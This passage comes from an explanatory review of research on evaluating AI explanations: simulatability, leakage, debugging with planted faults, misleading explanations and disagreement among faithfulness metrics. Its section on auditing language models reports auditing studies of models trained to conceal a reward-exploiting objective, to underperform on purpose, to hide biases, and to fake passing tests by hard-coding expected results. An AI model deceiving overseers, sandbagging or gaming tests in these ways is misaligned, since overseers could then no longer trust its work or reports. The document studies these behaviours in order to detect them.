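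The husky-or-wolf classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow, so a coarse map was enough to reveal its rule. No map helped people predict the classifier's answers for the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image influence the classifier but not which features of those parts matter. A bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's size or its shape matters. Consistent with this, they found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

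They also compared usefulness with the deletion score. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the least useful maps had among the best deletion scores. This is good evidence against using deletion scores to choose maps for people, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the deletion test has its own flaws.

A more direct test is to vary the correctness of the explanations on purpose. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked them to predict an AI's decisions. Their accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% correct explanations than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. At 85%, it was 6.6 points lower, which could be due to chance. Unfaithful explanations therefore harm prediction, but a study of this kind can miss the effect of moderate errors. Some participants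 also stayed near chance with fully correct explanations, and the researchers couldn't say why.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Someone who reads "I chose this answer because the patient has pneumonia" can predict the output without learning anything about the model, a problem researchers call leakage. Hase and Bansal prevented it in the forward test by explaining different inputs from the ones in the test, and Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test. Neither method works for testing whether a written explanation of an answer helps a reader predict that same answer.

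Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for this case. They train a language model, the simulator, to predict another model's answers, and then do the following:

1. The simulator predicts each answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
2. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the explanation counts as leaking.
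3. The researchers compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. The gain is the accuracy with both minus the accuracy with the input alone.
4. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the plain average of the two gains.

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the simulator gets 60 answers right from the input alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain of 25 points. For the other 20, it gets 10 right from the input and 8 with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 88 − 70 = 18 points, but the LAS is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5.

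The adjustment changed the ranking of explanations on a set of common-sense questions.

| Who wrote the explanations | Simulator's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People, explaining their own answers | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that explains every option before choosing one | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model that explains the answer it has chosen | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model that explains without reference to its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

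The third row has the best raw accuracy, but its explanations didn't help after controlling for leakage. Leakage was also the strongest predictor of high ratings from crowdworkers.

This only partly corrects for leakage. A leaking explanation still raises the score whenever the simulator would have got the answer wrong from the input alone, even if the explanation merely restates the answer. The two groups also count equally, so a few examples can have a large effect on the score. The simulator classifies about 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI as leaking, so half of the score there depends on the remaining 3%.

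### Language models as the audience

Replacing people with models makes these tests much faster. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) trained a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student received the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test, so they couldn't leak the teacher's answers. Of the explanation methods, attention helped the student most. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler network, this result doesn't show that the teacher relied on the words its attention marked.

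*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanations that language models give for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 said that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it isn't. To measure such mismatches, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Annotators then inferred the answer the explanation implied, skipping questions where it implied none. On one of the two tasks, GPT-4 could do this instead of the annotators.

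precision = follow-up questions where the model gives the implied answer / follow-up questions with an implied answer

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of them, its precision is 5/6. A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between these questions, so it is higher for explanations that apply to varied cases. On yes/no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or explained its answer afterwards. The correlation between precision and people's ratings of plausibility was about 0.02. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more precise.

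Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, so it includes any that would have been correct without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured the gain, meaning how much explanations improved predictions, and found that self-explanations helped for every model tested. But the results varied by dataset. On the Moral Machines dataset, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

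A language model may also ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the labels that text classifiers had chosen. The classifiers had mislabelled half of the texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Perhaps the same ambiguous texts mislead both models.

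Adding explanations produced only small gains for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. In a test with biographies, two methods both scored 0.712, although one associated the class "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other with "Dentistry" and "teeth".

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" forces the simulator to use the explanations, but it also reintroduces leakage. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that gave only the real name of the predicted class, and it outperformed every genuine method. They recommend including this baseline in every test that hides the names, and choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

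### Can a wrong explanation lead to correct predictions?

An explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on familiar inputs, even if the explanation is misleading. Someone using the toy classifier's misleading lung maps would predict its output well wherever stamps and cloudy lungs coincide. Correct predictions are therefore evidence for an explanation only on inputs where a competing explanation would lead to a different prediction.

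General knowledge of the task is often the hardest baseline for an explanation to beat. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model runs explanation tools and turns the results into text. An evaluator model read each explanation and predicted how edits to the input would change the explained model's output, and the researchers then ran that model to check. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no access to the explained model scored 0.74, while the paper's own method, FAX, scored 0.70. Guessing scores 0.5.

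They then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, such as blood glucose. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers. The language model without access fell to 0.60 in their tables, or 0.68 in their text. Most of the drop came from the reoffending data, and its score rose on the diabetes data, so this is only suggestive evidence that the language model had been relying on general knowledge.

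Kim and colleagues therefore built a harder test from a video game called Crafter. They trained three agents, rewarding one for finding diamonds and one for hoarding items, and penalising the third for attacking monsters. Because the agents were trained differently, knowing the game isn't enough to predict what a particular agent will do. The explanation method FAX splits a language model's draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. If the draft attributes an action to a search for iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the action changes. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of predictions based on FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the language model reconsidered its draft without running the agent, 18% were correct.

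The comparison favours FAX somewhat, because its claims have already passed tests with the kind of edit the evaluator uses. Kim and colleagues also note that they gave no other method the same number of extra agent runs, and that the study had no human participants. Still, the checks on the agent produced information that rewriting the text did not.

An explanation could predict every output without showing which internal steps produce them. Failed predictions are also ambiguous, because the explanation may be unfaithful or just too complex to use. Anyone who worked through the eight-feature apartment formula with a calculator would get the model's prices, up to rounding, so the formula is faithful and the people who guessed badly had trouble using it.

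## Do explanations help people find faults in a model?

Developers also use explanations to check whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they knew about the snow in advance. A hospital that buys the toy pneumonia classifier doesn't know about the stamp and would have to discover it from the explanations. To test whether people can do this, researchers build models with known faults and see whether people given explanations notice the faults.

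### Dog classifiers with planted bugs

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps made from gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

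Some of the bugs made the model give wrong labels. The researchers trained one model on random labels, reset the last layer of another to random weights, and tested a sound model on breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected all three models, mostly because of the labels. Anyone who can recognise a pug can see without a heat map that "Saint Bernard" is wrong, so these results show little about whether the maps help.

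A background bug was harder to notice. Every training photograph of a breed had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had these backgrounds too, so the model's labels were probably mostly right. The table shows the average ratings.

| Heat map | Sound model | Model trained on fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
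| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

When shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, participants doubted the faulty model more than the sound one, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. For every type of map, most participants reported that the faulty model's map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, so many noticed a sign of the fault but didn't act on it firmly.

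The study had no group without heat maps, and participants could see the staged backgrounds in the photographs themselves, so it is impossible to tell how much of their doubt came from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people may have relied on the labels because they know dogs, and might behave differently with images they can't judge.

Heat maps contain evidence of some bugs but not others. In an experiment without participants, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it relied on them, and the heat maps gave weight to the background. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for the mislabelled photographs looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels, so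 a developer couldn't have found the wrong labels by studying the maps.

### Faults that the user doesn't suspect

A tester who suspects the stamp can look for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied testers who don't suspect such a signal. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and recognising dog breeds. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who hadn't reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class it was planted in, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

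They then asked 200 people to rate, on the same scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned one of two groups about possible misleading signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images with the most influence on the output, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a category's score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

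| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV led warned participants to reject the faulty model. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks of testing, so people can use it to confirm a fault they already suspect but not to discover a new one.

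"Ineffective" is slightly too strong for the ratings, because people who got no warning rated the faulty model 3 with an explanation and 4 without one, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. The explanations may have caused some doubt, though not enough to stop a release. One-point differences are uncertain evidence here, however, because warned people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one. In a study by Colin and colleagues, heat maps did help participants discover that a classifier relied on snow, but those participants had been asked to work out the classifier's rule.

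The researchers also used the structural similarity index to compare the heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. The sound model didn't use the tag, but its maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A tester who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model depends on it. For the blurred background, the faulty model's maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so even a tester who suspected blur would have learned little from them.

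The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out reliable detection of spurious features from complete and linear attributions. These results add that Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop, which fall outside the theorem, have the same trouble. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues that some types may detect unknown signals after all. Such a score can show that the information is present in an explanation, but showing that people notice it requires a study with people.

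### Catching single wrong answers

People may find it easier to judge one answer than a whole model. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest score for the label. Others saw a heat map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted category. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on everyday objects (ImageNet) and on dog breeds.

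| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The similar images helped most with everyday objects, perhaps because people could see that a mislabelled bird lacked the colours of the species on the label. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly less accurate. A third of the images were classified correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third had been altered slightly to fool the classifier. Someone who called every label wrong would therefore score about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs.

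That mixture is much harder than normal use, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered images in their usual proportions. On everyday objects, the classifier alone would reach 80.8% if it rejected its own labels below a confidence threshold. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who saw heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But the map of the eye-catching object also helped, so the gain can't depend on information about the classifier. On the dogs, people who saw heat maps did worse than the classifier alone, and only people who saw similar images did better (82.9% against 81.1%).

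Machine-learning experts had similar results in a small follow-up on everyday objects. Five experts with GradCAM were right 68.0% of the time, and six with similar images were right 76.7% of the time.

Automatic scores barely predicted people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues correlated that accuracy with the Pointing Game and two other measures of how well a heat map overlaps a box that people had drawn around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on everyday objects, and the correlations for dog images or for Extremal Perturbation lay between −0.12 and 0.07. This is good evidence against choosing heat maps by these scores, but the comparison covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether heat maps with good scores help people catch wrong answers. The overlap scores also measure plausibility, so the result doesn't show whether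 a faithfulness score would predict people's accuracy better.

### Explanations that win trust for a bad model

An explanation can also make a fault harder to find. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a set of rules can match all of a model's predictions and still leave out the features the model uses. This can happen when features are strongly correlated, like the stamp and the cloudy lungs in the toy example.

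Researchers tested how explanations affected law students' trust in a model for bail decisions, which predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students had named race and gender as the features such a model most clearly shouldn't use, and past jail terms and missed court dates as the most relevant ones. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates, then generated three sets of rules that imitated it closely. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

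| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large for that. The rules misled people even though the researchers had told them the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In their written reasons, the students mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared.

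Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model with an interactive tool that could show its predictions for different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. Like the warned testers using TCAV, those students needed to know which question to ask. An auditor who can run the model could instead change a defendant's recorded race and see whether the prediction changes.

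The researchers here set out to mislead people, but people can also over-trust explanations when no one intends to mislead them. Kaur and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists placed too much trust in interpretability tools, so professional experience does not always prevent this mistake.

### Auditing language models for hidden behaviours

A fault in a language model may be a tendency that shows up only in some conversations, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Researchers test auditors with a game in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and people who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game on a model they had trained to pursue and conceal the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri,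 Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

The success of three teams shows that people can find a hidden objective, but it can't show how much any one tool contributed. That would take audits of the same model with and without the tool, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, as Bricken and colleagues had done for the model from the four-team game. The procedure was:

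1. Train a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Do this with example conversations in some versions and with documents that describe the behaviour in others.
2. Train the model not to confess, with either a milder or a stronger method. This gives 56 models.
3. Let the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chat with a model and use one additional tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens.
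4. Ask the agent for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decides whether any of them is right.
5. Repeat this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
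| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal signals toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper model, which writes varied prompts for the agent, they did no better than chat. Five tools that read or change the internals, including sparse autoencoders, raised the agent's average score from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did three to four points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

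Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. A model with a hidden bias against AI regulation had active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. With two of the tools that used a helper model, it found the bias in 15 of 16. The case is also limited evidence, because this model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools.

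In another case, the agent missed a fault that the features pointed to. The model hid its failures on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into the code. The autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger agent or a human expert might have made more of the same features, so a poor result here reflects the tool and its user together. The researchers also caution that faults introduced by narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that arise on their own.

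### What a study needs to support a claim of usefulness

Like the prediction studies, a study of fault-finding needs a group that does the same task without explanations. It also needs a sound model, because an explanation may simply make people suspicious. In this invented example, heat maps double the number of people who reject the faulty model:

| Testers see | Reject the faulty model | Reject the sound model | Difference |
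|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Predictions and heat maps | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The testers with heat maps are worse at telling the two models apart. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when people who used the map of the eye-catching object rejected more labels in general, and so caught more of the wrong ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes studies that avoid this problem. People compare two models that perform about equally well, only one of which has a bug, and choose the one they prefer, so suspicion alone can't help them.

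Participants must also not know what the fault is, or the study tests whether an explanation can confirm a suspicion. The fault shouldn't be obvious from the model's outputs, unlike the fault in the dog classifiers, which gave wrong labels.

Finally, a test should compare the explanation with a simple tool that a sensible developer would try anyway, such as similar training images or a batch of varied prompts, and put the same effort into both. In *AuditBench*, the limit of 25,000 tokens didn't count the tools' output, so part of the best tools' advantage may come from the helper model's extra work.

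| Study | Group without explanations | Fault unknown to users | Simple baseline tool | Sound cases for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | No | Not varied | No | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes, for one group | No | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, correct labels |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes, chat only | Yes | Yes | No |

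Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for nine wrong ones. Those false alarms would matter to a developer who had to investigate all ten guesses about a model with no faults.

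## What should be done when faithfulness metrics disagree?

When two attribution methods explain the same prediction differently, a developer may measure faithfulness to choose between them. But two metrics can rank the same explanations in different orders, so the choice may depend on the metric.

### When methods give different explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often find that the results disagree. All but one thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless, because LIME returns the weights of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

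Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. In the invented example below, two methods explain why a model rated a loan applicant as risky.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt raises the risk | Debt raises the risk |
| 2 | Income lowers it | Income raises it |
| 3 | Age raises it | Credit history lowers it |
| 4 | Credit history lowers it | Time in job raises it |

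- **Feature agreement** is the share of top features that appear in both lists, here 3 of 4.
- **Rank agreement** also requires the same position, which leaves 2 of 4.
- **Sign agreement** requires the same sign but not the same position, which also gives 2 of 4.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires both, which leaves only debt, or 1 of 4.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, among features the user chooses. For debt, income and credit history it is 3 of 3.
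- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the chosen features as a whole, and is 1 for the same three.

They then compared six attribution methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. On the defendant data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair did not agree with those in the other. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

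Some of this disagreement is harmless, because gradients and Integrated Gradients answer different questions.

The way people choose between conflicting explanations is worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two options, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a choice by plausibility. Of the fourteen participants who had met the problem at work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two would measure faithfulness.

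*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can all be wrong.

### When metrics rank the same explanations differently

Anyone measuring faithfulness needs to choose a metric. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used two metrics to rank four explanations of a model's output for a line from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One was sufficiency, which measures how much the model's score drops when only the top-ranked words remain. The other was the smallest share of top-ranked words that must be deleted to change the predicted class.

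| Explanation method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by deletions needed |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission (delete one word at a time) | 1 | 4 |
| Gradients | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |

When two faithfulness metrics disagree, the best explanation on one may be the worst on the other. To find out which metric to trust, researchers would like to test both on explanations whose faithfulness they already know. They can do this for simple models such as linear classifiers, but they don't know the true explanations of large networks, which is why they need the metrics. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to create images with known correct saliency maps, but this worked only for very simple models, and the results didn't match those from more complex ones.

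### Reliability without a known answer

Tomsett and colleagues drew on psychological testing, where researchers have a similar problem because nobody can observe a trait such as intelligence directly. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers can check reliability without knowing the true answer, though a reliable test isn't necessarily valid.

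They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector. One metric was AOPC, with either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. The other, which they call faithfulness, replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in score with the pixel's attribution. For each metric they asked three questions:

- **Do different images give the same ranking of methods?** They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.
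- **Do images that score well with one method also score well with the others?** The average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.67.
- **Do different metrics agree about the same method's maps?** The correlation between AOPC, with the most relevant pixels first, and the one-pixel metric ranged from 0.00 to 0.34.

The overall rankings were also unstable. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked best if the fill was the average colour, and SHAP ranked best if the fill was random. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked last and the edge detector ranked in the top two. The edge detector marks flat areas such as sky as irrelevant because they have few edges, and filling them with the average colour removes little information.

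These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that metrics can be unreliable. The test across images is also ambiguous. If SHAP explains pictures of frogs better and gradients explain pictures of trucks better, even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently from image to image and get a low alpha. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of these tests to newer metrics and repeats the warning that reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

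### Can a metric recognise a random explanation?

Chan and colleagues tried to get closer to validity with a measure they call diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(the metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, they need pairs in which u is known to be more faithful than v. They take u from an attribution method and give v random scores, reasoning that u is very likely more faithful because the method at least uses the model. They prove that if each pair has less than a 5% chance of u not being the more faithful one, the estimate is off by less than 5 percentage points.

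Of six metrics for text models, sufficiency and comprehensiveness (the drop in score when the top words are removed) had the highest diagnosticity, and the two that check whether the predicted class changes did worst. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also need only about six runs of the model regardless of text length, while the metrics based on correlation need roughly one run per word.

Nobody can check the 5% assumption, and the ROAR experiments found that several attribution methods did worse than random removal. Two of the methods that supply the "faithful" explanations, LIME and word omission, also work by removing words, which may favour metrics that do the same. Beating random scores is a weak test, because a metric could pass it and still be unable to make the most important distinction, between faithful and plausible explanations.

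Later results are less encouraging. Zhao and Aletras ran a test of this kind, a comparison with random explanations, and the hard versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency did badly. Diagnosticity also varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a good result on film reviews is weak support for using the metric on news. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations and uses edited models, which are a firmer basis than random scores because the researchers know what they changed.

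Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, explain the difficulty as a chain. Researchers can check a model's predictions against labels, but they can't check the explanation computed from the model, so they can't check a score computed from the explanation either. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. Their framework, MetaQuantus, therefore changes only the input or the model's parameters, which researchers can control, and looks for two failures:

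- **Too sensitive to noise.** A tiny change that leaves the prediction the same should leave the metric's score nearly the same.
- **Not sensitive enough to disruption.** If researchers randomise the input or the model, the score should change a lot.

A metric that fails either check is hard to defend, but a metric that passes both may still not measure faithfulness. For example, a metric that measures how much of a heat map lies over the lungs could pass both, because slight noise barely moves the map and random weights scramble it. That metric would be a reliable measure of plausibility.

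### Three metrics, three different winners

All of these tests treat disagreement as a sign that some metrics are defective. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that metrics can disagree because they measure different things. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if the metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input.

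They prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity treats an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change:

infidelity = average of (change predicted by the attribution − actual change)²

Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only features 1 and 2 present, the score is 1. It is 7 with only features 2 and 3, 6 with only features 3 and 4, and 5 with only features 1 and 4.

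| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

For explanation B, the gaps between the attributions and the actual drops are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4, which give a score of 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15.

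Each explanation scores best on one metric, and none of the metrics is wrong. Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But its top two, features 1 and 2, are almost useless without the other two, so they are far from enough to produce the score. The metrics disagree because the features interact. In a model that adds up separate positive effects, like the toy pneumonia classifier, the exact attribution would get the best possible result on all three metrics.

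Rank non-equivalence requires only one such case, so it shows that metrics can conflict and not how often they do.

### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues divide a metric into three components: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
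|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input with specified changes, often random | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | The drop in score, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Drop in score | None needed |
| AOPC | The input with more and more top features replaced | Drop in score | Average |
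| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | How much of the score survives | None needed |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC measure the model's response in the same way and differ only in the comparisons they use.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why metrics might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might fill in a shared but incomplete idea differently, or they might measure the same thing with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason best explains the metrics they studied. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate, but a highlighted passage doesn't come with a precise claim. It could mean that the answer depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a prediction about changes in the score, or just a ranking of the inputs.

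Their argument is convincing for these metrics, but their framework covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests that switch off internal components. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal process, as Jacovi and Goldberg's definition suggests, may define it differently, and the framework can't represent that disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanations and metrics they examined.

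### Reasons for refusing a loan

If faithfulness is incomplete, what is missing has to come from the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on adverse action notices. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't require a particular method of finding them, or an explanation of how or why a factor hurt the application. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

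Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

**The reference profile**

Suppose a model's risk score rises by 0.1 for each year missing from a credit history and by 0.02 for each percentage point of the credit limit used. An applicant has two years of history and uses 50% of the limit.

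| Reference profile | Contribution of short history | Contribution of high credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 3 years, 30% | 0.1 | 0.4 | High credit use |
| Very strong: 15 years, 20% | 1.3 | 0.6 | Short history |

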